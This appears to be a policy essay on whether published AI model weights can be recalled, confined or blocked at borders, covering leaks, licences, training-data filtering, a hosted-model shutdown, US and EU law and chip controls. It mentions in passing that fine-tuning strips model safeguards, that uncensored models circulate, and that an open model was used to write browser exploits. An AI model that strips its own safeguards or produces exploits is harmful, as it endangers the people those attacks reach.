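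On 29 January 2026, President Trump threatened to decertify every Canadian-made aircraft and impose a 50% tariff on those sold in the US unless Canada approved the jets. ch-aviation's *Trump threatens to "decertify" Canadian aircraft* noted that he had no direct legal mandate to decertify them. Gradek said that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented. Transport Canada approved the two older models in mid-February and the G700 and G800 on 23 February, while the icing question was still unresolved.

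Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, rejected suggestions that American pressure had influenced the decision. This is hard to believe entirely, since applications that had waited for years were approved within a month of the threat, though perhaps the reviews were nearly finished anyway. Trump's claim that Canada had been protecting Bombardier also has little evidence behind it, because Canada's regulator had a documented safety concern. But governments can easily suspect each other of protectionism when a national regulator can keep out a rival's product, and a threat to revoke certificates can pressure that regulator whether or not anyone could lawfully carry it out.

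The dispute continued after Canada's approvals. US-Canada trade talks collapsed in August, and in September Trump declared that Bombardier could no longer sell its planes in the US. ABC News' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier, which has an extensive US footprint* (2026) reported that he wanted the company to build them there. It was unclear how he could stop the deliveries, because the FAA had already approved the jets. Later that month, the administration banned imports of various Canadian drinks, dairy products and motorcycles but took no action against Bombardier.

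Trump dropped the threat in October, according to Reuters' *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026). Lawmakers from Kansas, including a Republican senator in a difficult re-election campaign, had called the White House. Bombardier employs 1,500 people in Wichita, and Trump said he had always thought of it as a Canadian company until he learned it had jobs in Kansas.

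## Can a model be withdrawn or confined after its weights are published?

A developer can delete the weights it has published, but not the copies that other people have made. Microsoft once deleted a model within hours but still failed to withdraw it. Licences can forbid certain uses or exclude whole regions, but they only restrict people who obey them. A developer has more control before publication, when it can leave an ability out of the model so that every copy lacks it. If the model stays on the provider's own servers, the provider can cut everyone off at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

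### How a model spreads

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its model Kimi K3 in late July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. The official files take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*, so they would fit on a two-terabyte hard drive.

A one-gigabit internet connection carries 125 megabytes per second, so K3 takes just under three and a half hours to download. K3 is among the largest open models, and most download much faster. A model with 4 billion parameters stored at sixteen bits each is 8 gigabytes, which takes about a minute.

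Few people own a computer that can run K3 at full size. But other developers soon made smaller versions by storing its weights less precisely, which usually reduces quality somewhat. Unsloth, which makes tools for running and training models, shrank K3 to about 594 gigabytes, which is small enough for a high-end workstation and takes 79 minutes to download. The page for another compressed version, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, includes a request for donations to cover storage costs.

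Compressed versions can add a lot to a model's circulation. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026) gives 30-day download figures for popular models and notes that the main figure for one of them, Ornith, leaves out 1.79 million downloads of its compressed version. One user or automated system can download the same files many times, so this is not a count of people.

People who can't run a model themselves can use it through a company that can. iGeeksBlog found that Ollama, a popular tool for running open models, offered K3 through the cloud. When Moonshot published the weights of an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November, Huawei announced that its AI systems could run it (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). A company with its own copy can keep offering the model even if Moonshot stops.

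Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards and publish the result. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags advertised that their safeguards had been removed. Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained.

### Attempts to take models back

The best-known early case was the leak of Meta's LLaMA models. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. People shared them over BitTorrent, which passes pieces of a file directly between users' computers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but BitTorrent had no central server from which anyone could delete the files, and they stayed in circulation.

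Microsoft acted faster in April 2024, when its researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, but if the test had later found something serious, Microsoft could not have withdrawn those copies.

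In the summer of 2026, Microsoft removed another set of models, Mage-Flow, a family of small models for making and editing images. It had published them on 22 July, according to Microsoft's *Mage*, the project's code page. The official Hugging Face pages went offline around the end of the month. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* noted that compressed versions from other users were still available. M-vdBerg's *Mage-Flow* is an unmodified copy of one of the models, which a Hugging Face user saved before the removal and later re-uploaded.

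It is unclear why Microsoft removed the models, or whether it minded that copies remained. M-vdBerg offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks. So the removal probably wasn't a serious attempt at a recall, but it shows how easily a model can remain available after its official page is gone.

The page for M-vdBerg's copy also gives an idea of how well officials could trace a model. It mentions checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, which anyone can use to confirm that a file is identical to the one M-vdBerg downloaded. This makes a checksum more reliable than the batch number on a box of pills, which a counterfeiter can print. But compressing or fine-tuning a model gives it a completely different checksum, and no checksum shows who has a copy. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of this copy, and M-vdBerg left the original's version number blank.

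Modified models are even harder to trace. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. It found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way which other models influenced theirs, for instance by supplying training data. A regulator that found a fault in one model would therefore struggle to list the others that might share it.

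Deleting a model still makes it harder to find, and companies that care about their reputation may stop using it. If the problem is a bug, most users will want the corrected version anyway, just as patients are usually glad to return contaminated pills. Deletion works much less well when a model is dangerous because of what it helps people do, since anyone who wants that help has good reason to keep the model.

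In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, warned in its *Recommendations* that once a capability appears in an open-weight model, it may be impossible to remove entirely from circulation, so restrictions work best before release. The agency did not think the evidence at the time justified any restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute has since described the growing hacking abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

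### Conditions on approvals and conditions in licences

Regulators can approve a risky medicine on strict conditions because they can check on the people who handle it. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, and only registered pharmacies could supply it. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests. A pharmacy that ignored the rules could lose its supply. Similarly, the regulators that let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again required new pilot training and could bar airlines that skipped it from flying the plane.

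Developers can set conditions on the use of their weights but struggle to enforce them, and many don't set any. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, about 21% came with an acceptable-use policy. About 61% had permissive licences, which allow almost any use.

The legal basis for these conditions is also uncertain. Standard open-source licences rely on copyright, and Chae and colleagues doubt that weights qualify for it, because copyright requires a human author. A developer could try to use contract law instead, but American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website only linked to and that the user may never have seen.

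Mage-Flow's terms illustrate another problem that Chae and colleagues describe. Microsoft states on its page that the models are for research only and not intended for use in products. But it published them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, share or sell the material. M-vdBerg cites that licence as permission to upload the copy. When Microsoft removed the models, it had already given the public permission to keep them in circulation.

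Some developers exclude whole regions in their licences. Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024 under terms that gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the versions that handle images. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea.

These exclusions slightly resemble import gates, but the developer writes them, probably to avoid European rules and lawsuits. They work only if people obey them. A large company in Munich will probably comply because Meta could sue it, but a criminal there can still run the files. Meta's terms also let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere build with the models, so the models would still affect Europe even if everyone complied.

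A government that approved publication with conditions would have much the same difficulty. It could require the developer to run more tests or use a stricter licence, because it can fine a company on its own territory. But it would have no practical way to enforce those conditions against someone who downloads the weights in another country.

### Leaving abilities out of the model

Safety training usually teaches a model to refuse requests it could otherwise carry out, so a user who removes the refusal can use the ability. If the developer instead keeps the relevant material out of the training data, the model may never learn the ability properly, and every copy will have the same limitation.

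Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 23 October 2026. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. It then tested how many real software flaws several models could exploit:

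| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot's filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of the tasks for the unfiltered version to 19% for the released model. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Its score was 48 percentage points higher than K3's, and the unfiltered version's was 57 points higher, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the increase.

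Two things probably limited the effect of the cuts. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it could filter only the added training, and whatever K3 had already learned about hacking remained. The added training also made the model better at programming in general, and programming skill combined with an understanding of how software fails is much of what an attacker needs.

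Moonshot's results are consistent with its modest aim. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's open model, so on this test its release added little to what an attacker could download elsewhere. The cuts also did little to hold back attackers, who could use DeepSeek's model instead.

A user who has the material that was filtered out can train the model on it, though this usually takes more skill and computing power than removing a refusal. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, who look for the same flaws as attackers but want to fix them.

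Still, filtering has the advantage that importing countries don't have to enforce it. The copies of K3.1 Pro in Kenya are somewhat worse at hacking whether or not Kenyan officials can find them. But Moonshot decided what to leave out and how much, and Kenya had no say in it.

### Switching off a hosted model

A hosted model can be withdrawn much more thoroughly than one whose weights are published. Anthropic received the US government's directive on its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, and announced the same day that it was disabling both for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described this as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and no medicine recall reaches so many people so quickly.

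CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and did not demand a general shutdown. But according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time. The company therefore cut off Americans as well.

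The order's justification is doubtful. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, but the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

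Hosting also lets a provider respond to misuse without shutting the whole model down. Anthropic monitored Fable 5 for attempts to get around its safeguards and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate. It expected someone to eventually find a method that worked on almost any request. Anthropic could then block the method or suspend the users involved.

This control has a disadvantage for other countries, which lost Fable 5 whatever their own regulators thought of it. One country's decision can determine whether a model is available everywhere, whether it permits the weights to be published or orders a hosted model withdrawn. Few governments have enough power over a provider to order a worldwide withdrawal, though. The US could do so because Anthropic is an American company.

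Some of a hosted model's abilities may survive even a worldwide shutdown. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs, which is called distillation. If he is right, anyone can now download a model with some of Fable's abilities, and Anthropic could not remove those abilities by switching Fable off.

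## Can a country build an import gate against published weights?

A country can control the businesses and public agencies that use published weights openly, because officials can inspect them, fine them or refuse to buy from them. It can do very little about someone who downloads the files and runs them in private. A government could restrict downloads, the sites that host the files, the cloud companies that run them, the businesses that build on them, its own software purchases, or access to the chips that large models need. American officials considered most of these options in 2025 and 2026, as Chinese open models became popular. The measures they adopted mainly cover government use and access to chips.

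### Can a government stop the download?

American trade law offers no clear way to stop a file at the border. The US International Trade Commission can block imports that infringe patents or involve other unfair competition, but a 2015 court decision limited this power to physical goods.

In the case, ClearCorrect, a Texas maker of clear plastic dental braces, had technicians in Pakistan design digital models of patients' teeth and send it the files. It then 3D-printed the models in Texas and moulded braces over them. A competitor complained that this infringed its patents, and the Commission ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files. An appeals court overturned the order two to one. The law covers "articles", and the court held that digital transmissions are not articles, according to Goodwin's *ITC Has No Authority to Block Electronic Transmission of Infringing Digital Objects* (2015).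 *ClearCorrect Operating, LLC v. International Trade Commission* (Beise, 2016) reports that the court took the word to mean "material things" and later refused to rehear the case.

No court has applied this decision to model weights, but it is hard to see why a file of weights from Beijing would count as an article if a digital model of teeth from Pakistan does not. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* recommends the Commission as the place for an American developer to complain that a Chinese company has stolen its work. The ClearCorrect decision would be an obstacle to that complaint. The law is also about unfair competition, so it wouldn't help a government whose only complaint is that a model is dangerous.

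The president has broader powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the government block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. But Congress has exempted "information or informational materials", in any format and however sent. The law's examples include films, artworks and CD-ROMs. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped President Trump from banning TikTok, because the app's users were exchanging videos.

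Nobody knows whether the exemption covers weights, and a court could reasonably rule either way. Anyone can get a copy of a published model and study it as they would a book, but most people want a model for what it does, as they would a machine.

Congress could pass a new law instead. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, taken from export-control law. Critics pointed out that the bill might apply to an American who had only downloaded DeepSeek, a popular Chinese model. The bill did not become law, and Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, doubts that a true ban on downloads would be lawful.

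A ban would also be hard to enforce. An internet provider can see that a customer has received a lot of encrypted data, but it can't easily tell whether the data is a model or a video game. The police would probably find the downloader only after the person had done something else to attract their attention.

### What happened when China blocked Hugging Face

Officials can find a hosting site more easily than they can find its users. Congress's 2024 law against TikTok threatened app stores and hosting companies with large fines but did not penalize users. A similar law could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove particular models. Many people would then give up, but a determined person could still get a copy from a foreign site or another user.

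China has gone further and blocked the whole site. Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, and the government did not publicly explain why. Chinese developers can still get many foreign models from ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. Volunteers also run mirrors of Hugging Face. Two of the smaller models that DeepSeek published in January 2025 were further-trained versions of Meta's Llama.

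China's block on Hugging Face shows how little blocking one site achieves when copies are available on another. It isn't a good test of what a determined government could do, because China tolerated the domestic copies when it could have ordered Alibaba to delete them. China may also have been more worried about what people could post and read on Hugging Face than about the models.

China controls AI services much more tightly than model files. Just Security notes that anyone offering a model to the Chinese public, whether the developer is Chinese or foreign, must first submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets the content rules. In 2024 guidance, a national standards committee told companies that build public services on someone else's model to use a registered one. So a Chinese company could experiment with Llama internally but would have trouble launching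 a public chatbot with it.

### Cloud companies and the supply-chain power

Most users of the largest open models rent access from companies that host the models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. By 2026 they had about 61% of the usage among its top models, according to Lawfare. A government could reach much of this use by regulating a fairly small number of hosting companies.

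The US Commerce Department may already have the power to do so. Its programme for information and communications technology can prohibit deals that involve technology from China, Russia and a few other countries. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* argues that the department could use it to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to servers in China. There are two precedents:

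- In June 2024, the department banned the antivirus software of one company, Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to cooperate with the intelligence services.
- In January 2025, it restricted a whole category of products, internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian technology.

The Kaspersky ban let existing customers keep the software but stopped Kaspersky from sending them updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless. A ban on weights would lack this advantage because a model keeps working without updates. A ban on hosting would stop American clouds from offering new Chinese models and could make them drop old ones, but a company with its own copy could keep using it.

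The Commerce Department's power over weights is also untested. The programme rests on the 1977 emergency-powers law, so the exemption for informational materials presumably applies. The executive order behind the programme covers dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and an interest in a contract can count. Kimi K3 might qualify because its licence requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The argument would be weaker for a model whose licence lets anyone host it for free without contacting the developer.

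American rules wouldn't cover every cloud company either. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that a US startup had improved, or to an altered version hosted in Europe. A careful law could define how the ban applies in both cases, but the US would still need European help to enforce it against the version hosted in Europe.

### Which businesses could a government stop?

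Regulators had some success against DeepSeek when they treated it as a company offering an app. In January 2025, Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea got the company to suspend new downloads in February, and the app returned in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy practices. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices.

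These actions left the model itself available. The app ran on servers in China, but anyone could host the R1 model behind it, and American companies including Microsoft already did (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Perplexity, an American search company, published an altered version of R1 that would answer questions DeepSeek's version avoided.

The regulators hadn't necessarily failed, since they mainly wanted to protect people's data and a copy of R1 on a server in Milan doesn't send anything to China. But they could act against the app because it needed an app store and a connection to DeepSeek's servers, and a downloaded model needs neither.

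Businesses that build on weights fall in between. In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another congressional committee began investigating why American companies were adopting Chinese models. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb was running customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb's AI assistant handled about 80,000 interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

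The investigators therefore had no invoice or shipping record to follow. The amount of computing wouldn't necessarily have revealed Airbnb's use either, because 80,000 interactions a day is slightly less than one a second. They learned what Airbnb was running because it is a well-known company that answers questions from Congress.

Even a cooperative company may not know where its software came from. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a case where the origin was still clear. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in at its own systems in July 2026, it used Nvidia's GLM-5.2 NVFP4, a compressed version of a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. If the name had been less informative and the model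 had passed through two more suppliers, the buyer might not have known where it came from.

A government could require companies to disclose which models their products contain, much as food companies list ingredients. Honest suppliers would pass the information along. The rule would work least well for companies that had altered a model to hide its origin, and an auditor couldn't always prove the alteration.

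### What the US considered and what it did

The US has most readily used limits on its own purchasing, because a government needs no special authority to refuse to buy something. According to FDD (2025), an American think tank, the Navy and NASA restricted DeepSeek, and in June 2025 lawmakers introduced the No Adversarial AI Act to limit federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress had enacted by September 2026 worked through government purchasing.

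Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived interest in a broader ban on Chinese models. Four days later, Axios reported that the Trump administration was again considering one, citing cybersecurity concerns (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then threatened to sanction and blacklist Chinese firms that secretly distilled American models. Officials also discussed declaring a national emergency, making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and requiring companies to disclose their use of them.

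The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans can export to a company, but it doesn't forbid them to use what the company publishes. The department added Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, to the list in January 2025. Zhipu released a new open-weight model in 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US government's standards institute called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

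The technology industry quickly objected to broad restrictions. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which eventually had more than 230 signatories. They argued that open models strengthen competition, let customers control their own data and give defenders tools comparable to attackers' tools. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but warned against "premature restrictions".

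The letter never mentions China, which let companies defend open models without defending Chinese ones. Many signatories also had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and DoorDash, which the House committees were investigating, was using Chinese models. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but the letter includes little about what a government should do if a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

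Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Anthropic wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and measures to stop Chinese firms from copying American models. Its competitors suspect that these policies would benefit Anthropic by removing some of its cheapest rivals.

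Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote in late July that new blacklistings seemed certain. By mid-October there had been none, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, and Congress was again concentrating on what the government buys:

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | The Pentagon | Law since December 2025 |
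| Blacklisting Moonshot | Americans exporting to Moonshot | Not done by mid-October 2026 |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | American hosting companies | Under discussion in July 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies selling them software | Introduced on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Pentagon, for models from ten named developers | Not law by mid-October 2026 |
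| Licences for overseas computing power | Suppliers of advanced US chips to Chinese companies abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The Senate's bill would also cover models made by fine-tuning, compressing, merging or distilling a restricted one, including Nvidia's version of the Z.ai model. Distillation would be the hardest to police, because a model trained on another model's answers contains none of that model's weights.

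The two House committees published their findings on 20 November. They compared Chinese models with the Huawei telecoms equipment that Congress had paid about $5 billion to remove from American networks. They called for cheaper American alternatives, better records of which models are in use and more cooperation with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees also cautioned companies against using Chinese models. At the start of December 2026, the US still had no general ban on private companies using these models.

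### When does a model enter the EU market?

The EU has a more developed answer, because its AI Act treats a model as a product placed on the market. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider can do this by putting the model on a public site for download. A developer in Beijing can therefore enter the EU market by uploading a file, without an office or a paying customer in Europe.

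The Act exempts many open models from some of the paperwork, but not those with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess and reduce serious dangers. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A licence that requires some businesses to get separate permission, as Kimi K3's does, probably disqualifies a model from the exemption whether or not it poses systemic risk.

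Some developers try to avoid these duties by excluding the EU in their licences. Suppose a developer clearly forbids distributing or using its model in the EU, including as part of another product, but a company in Munich builds the model into an office assistant and sells it there anyway. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Munich company becomes the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. It would have to document another company's training, possibly without access to the records.

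This rule is sensible because it gives officials someone in Europe to hold responsible. It will probably discourage most companies from using excluded models in products. But someone who downloads such a model for personal use hasn't placed it on the market, and the Act largely exempts private users. A criminal using it for fraud would already be breaking other laws and is unlikely to obey this one.

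The rule also misses many dangerous changes to a model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification is large, generally using at least a third of the computing power that went into the original. Gomes cites findings by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Other rules may apply to a product built with the altered model, but the person who removed the safeguards does not necessarily become the model's provider.

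If a model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that break the rules for these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withdrawing a product, unlike recalling it, only stops further supply.

An order to withdraw published weights could still do some good. The developer could delete the official files, and European cloud companies would probably stop offering the model once they knew about the order. Banks and hospitals would look for a replacement. But the developer couldn't recall copies that other people had made, and a developer with no business in Europe might ignore the order and the fine.

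### Could control move to the chips?

Chips are much easier to control than files, since they are expensive to make and nobody can copy them over the internet. Gomes argues that governments should therefore focus on hardware. Some proposed chips would keep records that let inspectors check what the chips had run, and could limit large unauthorised jobs. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Countries could then keep the benefits of open weights while watching for the most dangerous uses.

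The US already uses its lead in designing AI chips to set conditions on some chip exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), companies seeking certain export licences must show how their customers will prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips, and customers that offer AI as a service must promise not to transfer model weights secretly. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres outside China.

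These controls can delay new models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.ai's next flagship model was also late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could push it into 2027. But Z.ai released a smaller model in November, and the rule doesn't affect models people have already downloaded.

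Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Even Kimi K3 fits on a high-end workstation when compressed, and smaller models run on ordinary laptops. To stop private use, chip controls would have to cover millions of machines, including those bought before the controls existed. Governments would also have to decide how closely they were willing to monitor people's computers.

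Chip controls can be evaded too. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Chinese alternatives are also improving. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reports that K3 could run on Alibaba and Huawei chips by the day after its weights were released. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, concludes that AI hardware controls bring limited benefits, but expects many software controls to be ineffective.

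Most countries couldn't use this gate alone. Gomes cites estimates that the US has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. Only 39 countries host a public cloud region. Kenya could require data centres on its territory to report what they run, but it cannot control who can buy Nvidia's chips.

A government can still protect people who want protection or have something to lose by breaking the rules. If a Chinese model writes insecure code or gives distorted answers about history, a country can keep it out of ministries, banks and the most popular apps, where it would affect the most people. But the country can't keep the model away from someone who wants to use it to hack into a bank, because that person has good reason to hide the copy and may live abroad.

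## Who bears the harm when one country approves too easily?

Countries can usually protect their own patients from a dangerous medicine approved elsewhere by refusing it, but if one country lets a developer publish a dangerous model, people can suffer anywhere, including in countries that ban it. The approving country may profit from the release while bearing only a fraction of the damage. How much harm it would prevent by blocking the release depends on what attackers can already download. Blocking it would also deprive many people who would have used the model well.

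### Harm that arrives without the product

An import gate can fail to keep a product out, as it did when American doctors handed out samples of thalidomide. But thalidomide caused birth defects only in the children of women who took it, so a country could prevent them by keeping out the tablets.

A country could keep a model out entirely and still not protect its people from it. Suppose Kenya removed every copy of a model that is good at hacking from within its borders. A criminal abroad could still use the model to break into a bank in Nairobi. The attacker's commands would reach the bank's network, but the model's weights would never enter Kenya. Among medicines, the closest parallel is antibiotic resistance.

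Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, demonstrated the problem in October 2026. Its *Open-weight models* describes how researchers there used GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes before sending them to users, which revealed flaws that users' browsers still had. For six Firefox releases, the model produced attacks that needed one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. A ban on GLM 5.3 in Kenya would not protect Firefox users there from attackers in other countries.

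Other harms mostly stay in the country where someone uses the model:

| Harm | Where the victims usually are | Would a ban in the victims' country help? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code or bad medical advice | In the user's country | Yes, if businesses and the public obey it |
| Distorted answers about history or politics | In the user's country | Yes, for popular apps and public agencies |
| Fake sexual images | Often near the user, sometimes abroad | A little |
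| Fraud and impersonation | Anywhere, since a model can write in the victim's language | Very little |
| Hacking | Anywhere with an internet connection | Hardly at all |
| Help with a biological weapon | At the site of the attack, then wherever the disease spreads | Hardly at all |

The most serious harms are among those that a national ban is least effective against. Developers try to prevent these harms with safeguards, but users can remove safeguards from open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than those on American models.

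Criminals can misuse hosted models across borders too, but the provider has a chance to notice and block their access. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper therefore argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that both the risks and the benefits of open models are more global than those of closed ones.

### Ten countries and one release

Suppose there are ten countries of equal size. Releasing a product would bring each of them benefits worth 3 and damage worth 5. The developer's home country would gain a further 4 in profits, jobs and taxes.

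A medicine does damage only in the countries where people take it. The home country approves it because it gains 2 (3 + 4 − 5). Each of the other nine countries would lose 2, so they refuse it and end up with 0, and the world as a whole gains 2.

If the product is a model and the home country permits publication, the home country still gains 2. The other nine countries get the benefits and the damage whether they want them or not, and each loses 2. Together they lose 18, so the world as a whole loses 16.

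The other nine could try to ban the model. But if attackers abroad cause all the damage, a country whose businesses obey the ban gives up the benefit of 3 and still suffers the damage of 5. Once the weights are public, the country is better off letting its people use them. So even if a country's companies have widely adopted a published model, that is poor evidence that the country would have approved its release.

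| Situation | Home country | Each of the other nine | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, and the others refuse it | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Published model, and everyone uses it | +2 | −2 | −16 |
| Published model, and the others ban it but attackers abroad do all the damage | +2 | −5 | −43 |

The home government serves its own interests by approving any release where the damage to each country exceeds the benefit by less than 4, because its extra gain of 4 covers its own loss. For the world to come out ahead, that gain has to cover the losses of all ten equal countries, so each country's net loss must be below 0.4. The home government therefore tolerates ten times as much net damage as would be best for everyone.

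Countries would suffer different shares of the damage, so the distortion is smaller in some cases. A government whose country would suffer a quarter of the world's damage would tolerate only four times as much risk as it should. This helps somewhat, because most leading developers are in the US and China, which have a lot to lose. But criminals often spare victims in their own country to avoid trouble with the local police, which lowers the home country's share.

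The nine could in principle pay the home country not to publish. They would save 18, and the home country should accept anything above 2. But each of the nine would prefer the others to pay, and they would have to reach a deal before publication.

The same problem arises when the home government is too cautious. With all the signs reversed, each country would gain 5 and lose 3, and the home country would lose a further 4, perhaps because a free model would take customers from its companies that sell hosted AI. The home country would be 2 worse off, so it would refuse. The maker of a medicine could then apply in the other nine countries, which would gain 18 between them. But if the home government forbids a developer to publish its weights, nobody gets them, and the world misses a net gain of 16. The developer might still offer hosted access, which would recover part of the benefit.

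### The unilateralist's curse

The home government in this example puts its own country first. A harmful release can also happen when every government wants what is best for the world, because one of them may misjudge the release.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the climate gets colder for everyone. When any member of a group can take an action that affects them all, the most optimistic member effectively decides, and that member has probably overestimated the benefits.

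Suppose no government should permit the publication of a particular model, and each of ten regulators has a 5% chance of approving it by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For N regulators with an error rate of p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Import gates would confine the effects of a mistaken approval to the country that made it, but published weights would spread to the other countries too.

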